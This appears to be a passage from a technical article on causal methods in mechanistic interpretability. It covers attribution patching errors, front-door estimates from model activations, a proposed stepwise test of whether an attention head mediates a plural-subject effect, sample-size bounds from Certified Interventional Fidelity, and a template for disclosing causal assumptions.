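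*reward-lens* tested another shortcut on the attention and MLP blocks of two models that score answers. The shortcut adds up each component's direct contribution to the output and ignores its effects through later layers.

| Fast estimate | Model | Correlation with exact patching |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | Language model (connections) | 0.52 |
| Attribution patching | GR00T N1.7 (robot control) | 0.95 |
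| Attribution patching | π0.5 (robot control) | 0.09 |
| Direct contribution | Skywork (scores answers) | −0.26 (ranks) |
| Direct contribution | ArmoRM (scores answers) | −0.03 (ranks) |

The two negative figures may be partly due to noise, since the patching used only the first pair of answers in each category. Direct contributions also don't always mislead, since *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that they agreed closely with the effects of ablating attention heads on its own test questions.

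Some attribution patching errors are easy to correct. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2, so patching a few components exactly can remove most of it. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) identifies curvature as the main source of error and adds a term for it. In the example above, that term is −t², and including it gives the right answer.

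However, we can learn little about confounding from these comparisons. Attribution patching approximates an intervention because a gradient describes what happens when one activation changes while its bypass stays fixed. We can't use it to measure how far off a prediction from ordinary runs would be.

### The missing front-door comparison

As of December 2026, no published study appears to compare a front-door estimate made from activations with the matching intervention. Fotouhi and colleagues' related estimates for toxic answers have no such benchmark. *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models* (2025) uses front-door adjustment with a model's written reasoning, not its activations, as the mediator.

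Jung and colleagues scored front-door estimates against known effects in 40 simulated worlds. In those worlds, the treatment acts entirely through the mediator by design, so the scores measure how well each estimator works when the assumptions hold.

Researchers who can set an activation by hand can measure its effect without the front-door formula, which may be why nobody has compared the formula's estimates with the results of direct interventions. The comparison would still be useful because it would test whether the causal graph behind a claim leads to correct predictions.

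### A proposed test

The test proposed here combines parts from published work, but no study has yet run them together. One claim it could test is that a single attention head carries the effect of a plural subject on whether a model continues with "are" or "is".

1. Fix the design in advance. This means choosing the prompts, the head and token position, the measure of the outcome, and the largest discrepancy that would count as negligible. The prompts should be new ones that nobody used to find the head.
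2. Predict the head's effect from ordinary runs. Sort its activations into levels, such as low and high, and compare outcomes between levels among prompts with the same kind of subject. Then calculate the front-door estimate of the subject's total effect. Record both numbers before anyone sees an intervention.
3. Set the head by hand. Keep the prompt, replace the head's activation with one from the other level, and compare the change in the outcome with the prediction. Do this in both directions.
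4. Hold the head fixed and change the subject from singular to plural. Repeat this with the head fixed at each of its levels.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 under other conditions: after removing the behaviour's main components together, at several doses, and with several replacement values.

Step 1 guards against choosing a standard after seeing the result. It should also include checks that the intervention code works. The architecture guarantees that putting a head's own activation back leaves the output unchanged, and that holding the whole residual stream fixed at every position removes the prompt's entire effect. If either check fails, the code has a bug and the test is inconclusive.

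*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) followed a rule of this kind. Its steering method failed a check, so the paper reported the result as uninterpretable. In a later exploratory experiment, swapping a state changed the model's final answer in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. The paper did not conclude that the state has no effect on the answer, because it had not specified in advance how small an effect would count as none.

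Step 2 tests positivity. If high activations occur only with plural subjects, high and low activations cannot be compared among prompts with the same kind of subject, and the observational claim fails here. The interventions in steps 3 and 4 can still go ahead.

Step 3 tests whether the mediator is unconfounded. If the predicted effect is much larger than the measured one, something else in the prompt probably varies with the head and affects the verb through the bypass. Each test should use the same component, because picking the best component separately for each test would make every test easier to pass. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does this by applying ablation and both directions of patching to one selected set.

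Step 4 tests for complete mediation. With the head fixed, any change in the verb must have come through the bypass. Researchers should report the average size of the change, regardless of direction, as well as the average change. If the bypass pushes equally towards "are" on half the prompts and towards "is" on the other half, the average change is zero even though mediation is incomplete on every prompt.

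The repetitions in step 5 show how far a result extends. If a bypass appears only after researchers remove the main components, that suggests a backup of the kind Gong and colleagues looked for, and limits the claim to the intact model. Varying the dose, on the scale that Ahmad and colleagues introduced, helps explain a failure in step 3. If responses are roughly linear, confounding should make the prediction wrong by about the same proportion at every dose. If the prediction fails only at large doses, that suggests a curved response or values outside the normal range.

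If a claim passes or fails depending on the value that replaces the activation, researchers have to state which replacement the claim assumes. Agreement between replacements is reassuring, but *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) warns that two interventions can agree even when the explanation is incorrect.

The toy network with varied wording, from the section on architecture, shows what the steps would find. There the output is Y = 0.6M + 0.4B, and M copies X in 80% of prompts while the wording decides it in the rest. The bypass B either copies X or always matches M:

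| Quantity | B copies X | B matches M |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted effect of M (step 2) | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Effect of setting M by hand (step 3) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Effect of changing X with M held fixed (step 4) | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Front-door estimate of the total effect (step 2) | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| True total effect | 0.88 | 0.80 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, the first network passes step 3 but fails step 4, so M is unconfounded but not a complete mediator. The second network fails both, even though its front-door estimate of the total effect is exactly right.

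### How many trials are enough

Asiaee's Certified Interventional Fidelity (CIF) provides the statistics for this kind of test. The experimenter first declares an estimand, the exact quantity to be estimated. In CIF, this is the average of a score between 0 and 1 over a stated population of prompts and a stated way of choosing interventions.

In one experiment, Asiaee compressed a network that reads handwritten digits, then swapped activations between images in both the original and compressed networks. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best compressed version agreed with the original 99% of the time. At a 50% chance, the same version agreed only 69% of the time. A claim about how well the two networks agree should therefore include the swap rate.

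If researchers fix the number of trials n in advance, a standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality gives the number they need for a margin of error ε with confidence 1 − δ:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. A margin of 0.05 requires 738 trials, and a margin of 0.02 requires 4,612. The bound holds for any score between 0 and 1, however the values are distributed.

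Two features of the proposed test raise the number of trials needed. First, step 3 measures the difference between a prediction and a result, which can range from −1 to 1. Doubling the range quadruples the requirement, to 2,952 trials for a margin of 0.05, and the prediction has its own sampling error. Second, the test searches many components. To make the intervals for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small hold simultaneously, a researcher can divide δ by 144, which raises the requirement from 738 to 1,732 trials per head.

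The bound doesn't hold if researchers check the results repeatedly and stop when they like them, because chance alone will eventually produce a favourable result. CIF therefore uses confidence sequences, which are intervals constructed so that, with 95% probability, all of them contain the true value, no matter how often researchers check. The simplest version allocates a little of the permitted 5% error to each trial, which makes the intervals wide. After 2,000 trials the margin is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for a single check planned in advance.

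A second version usually gives a much narrower range for the true average. For each possible value, it uses an imaginary gambler who bets against that value. CIF rules out the value if the gambler ever multiplies the starting stake by 20, because the chance of that is at most 5% if the value is right. When scores vary little from trial to trial, CIF rules out wrong values quickly.

Asiaee applied both versions to IOI circuits in GPT-2 small. The score was recovery after denoising, with values below 0 counted as 0 and values above 1 counted as 1. With the betting method, the margin after 2,000 trials was about 0.005. The number of trials needed to establish that recovery exceeds a threshold was:

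| Circuit | Estimated recovery | Trials to establish at least 90% | Trials to establish at least 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads | 96.4% | 110 | 840 |
| 7 heads | 95.9% | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 heads | 97.0% | 104 | 413 |
| 11 heads | 97.1% | 104 | 369 |
| 13 heads | 97.2% | 102 | 357 |

The simpler method needed 1,875 trials to establish 90% for the largest circuit and could not establish 95% for any of them within 2,000.

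Restoring the three-head circuit, which consists of name movers, recovers 96% of the behaviour. But Wang and colleagues found that ablating the name movers barely lowers the margin. A narrow interval around a denoising score therefore can't rule out a bypass. More generally, Asiaee notes that CIF addresses how to estimate a quantity from limited data, not whether that quantity captures the causal structure of interest.

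CIF also lets researchers concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, then reweights the results so that they still describe the original population. In Asiaee's comparison, however, ordinary random sampling needed the fewest trials at the median, both to show that a poor explanation falls short (88, against 118 and 201 for two targeted methods) and to confirm a good one.

A claim should pass the proposed test only if the whole interval lies within the tolerance chosen in step 1. If the whole interval lies outside the tolerance, the claim fails. If the interval crosses the limit, the result is inconclusive, which will often happen in small experiments.

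### Disclosing the assumptions

Running such a test is of limited use to readers if the paper doesn't say which assumptions it was meant to support. In *Position*, Lin and Liu propose a disclosure template with five requirements:

1. The abstract says whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
2. If the claim is causal, the abstract names the identification strategy behind it.
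3. A numbered section lists each assumption, why it is plausible, and what evidence supports it.
4. For each core assumption, the paper gives a test, an analysis of what happens if it is violated, or a description of the finding that would count against it.
5. The paper discusses how its conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu illustrate the template with the IOI circuit. Under it, the IOI paper would list three assumptions: the circuit includes every pathway for the task, patching does not activate parallel pathways, and the difference in logits captures the behaviour of interest. Wang and colleagues had tested their circuit's completeness and reported that it failed the hardest version of the test. With the template, they would also have stated what that failure meant for the causal claim.

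An entry for the attention head in the proposed test might state that the head carries the whole effect of a plural subject and cite the result of step 4 as evidence. If step 4 found a bypass, the entry would limit the paper's conclusion to the part of the effect that passes through the head.

Lin and Liu consider two objections to the template, that formal disclosure is premature and that authors would fill the section with boilerplate. They reply that the template imposes no particular causal framework, and that reviewers should look for substantive assumptions instead of ticking boxes. But reviewers may not agree on what is substantive. When another person re-coded how well the 30 audited papers disclosed their assumptions, agreement with the earlier codes was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.08). Lin and Liu take this disagreement as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly,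 but it could also mean that the standard is hard to apply.

Testing a claim by patching activations takes four runs for each pair of prompts, two ordinary and two patched, so 738 pairs require 2,952 runs for a single component with one replacement value. Three replacement values raise the total to 5,904. Repeating the test at other doses or after removing other components adds more runs. This takes little compute for GPT-2 but a considerable amount for the largest models.

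Nobody has measured how much work the template would create or whether it would make causal claims more accurate. The template applies only to papers that use causal language, so some authors might avoid that language instead of testing their assumptions.
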